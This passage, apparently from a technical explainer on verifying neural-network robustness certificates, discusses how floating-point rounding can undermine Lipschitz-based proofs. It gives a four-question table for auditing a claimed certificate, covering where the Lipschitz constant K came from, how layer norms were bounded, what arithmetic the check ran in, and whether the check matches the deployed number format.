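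This test is slightly circular because Manino and colleagues label half the properties as true based on a Lipschitz proof in real arithmetic, which rounding could in principle invalidate. The limits are probably loose enough for this not to matter. Program-level verification is far from handling image classifiers, so an error allowance or outward rounding is the practical choice for them.

### Auditing a claimed certificate

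A reader who is given a certificate can ask four questions about it:

| Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where did K come from? | a proof from the weights | the largest sampled gradient, a slope between samples, or CLEVER |
| How did the software compute the layer norms? | a proved upper bound, rounded up | power iteration alone, even if the estimate had settled |
| In what arithmetic did the check run? | outward-rounded intervals, or ordinary arithmetic with a proved allowance of 2E | ordinary floating point with no allowance |
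| Does the result cover the program in use? | yes: same code and number format, or an E that covers both versions | no: for example, the check used 32-bit numbers and the product uses 8-bit ones |
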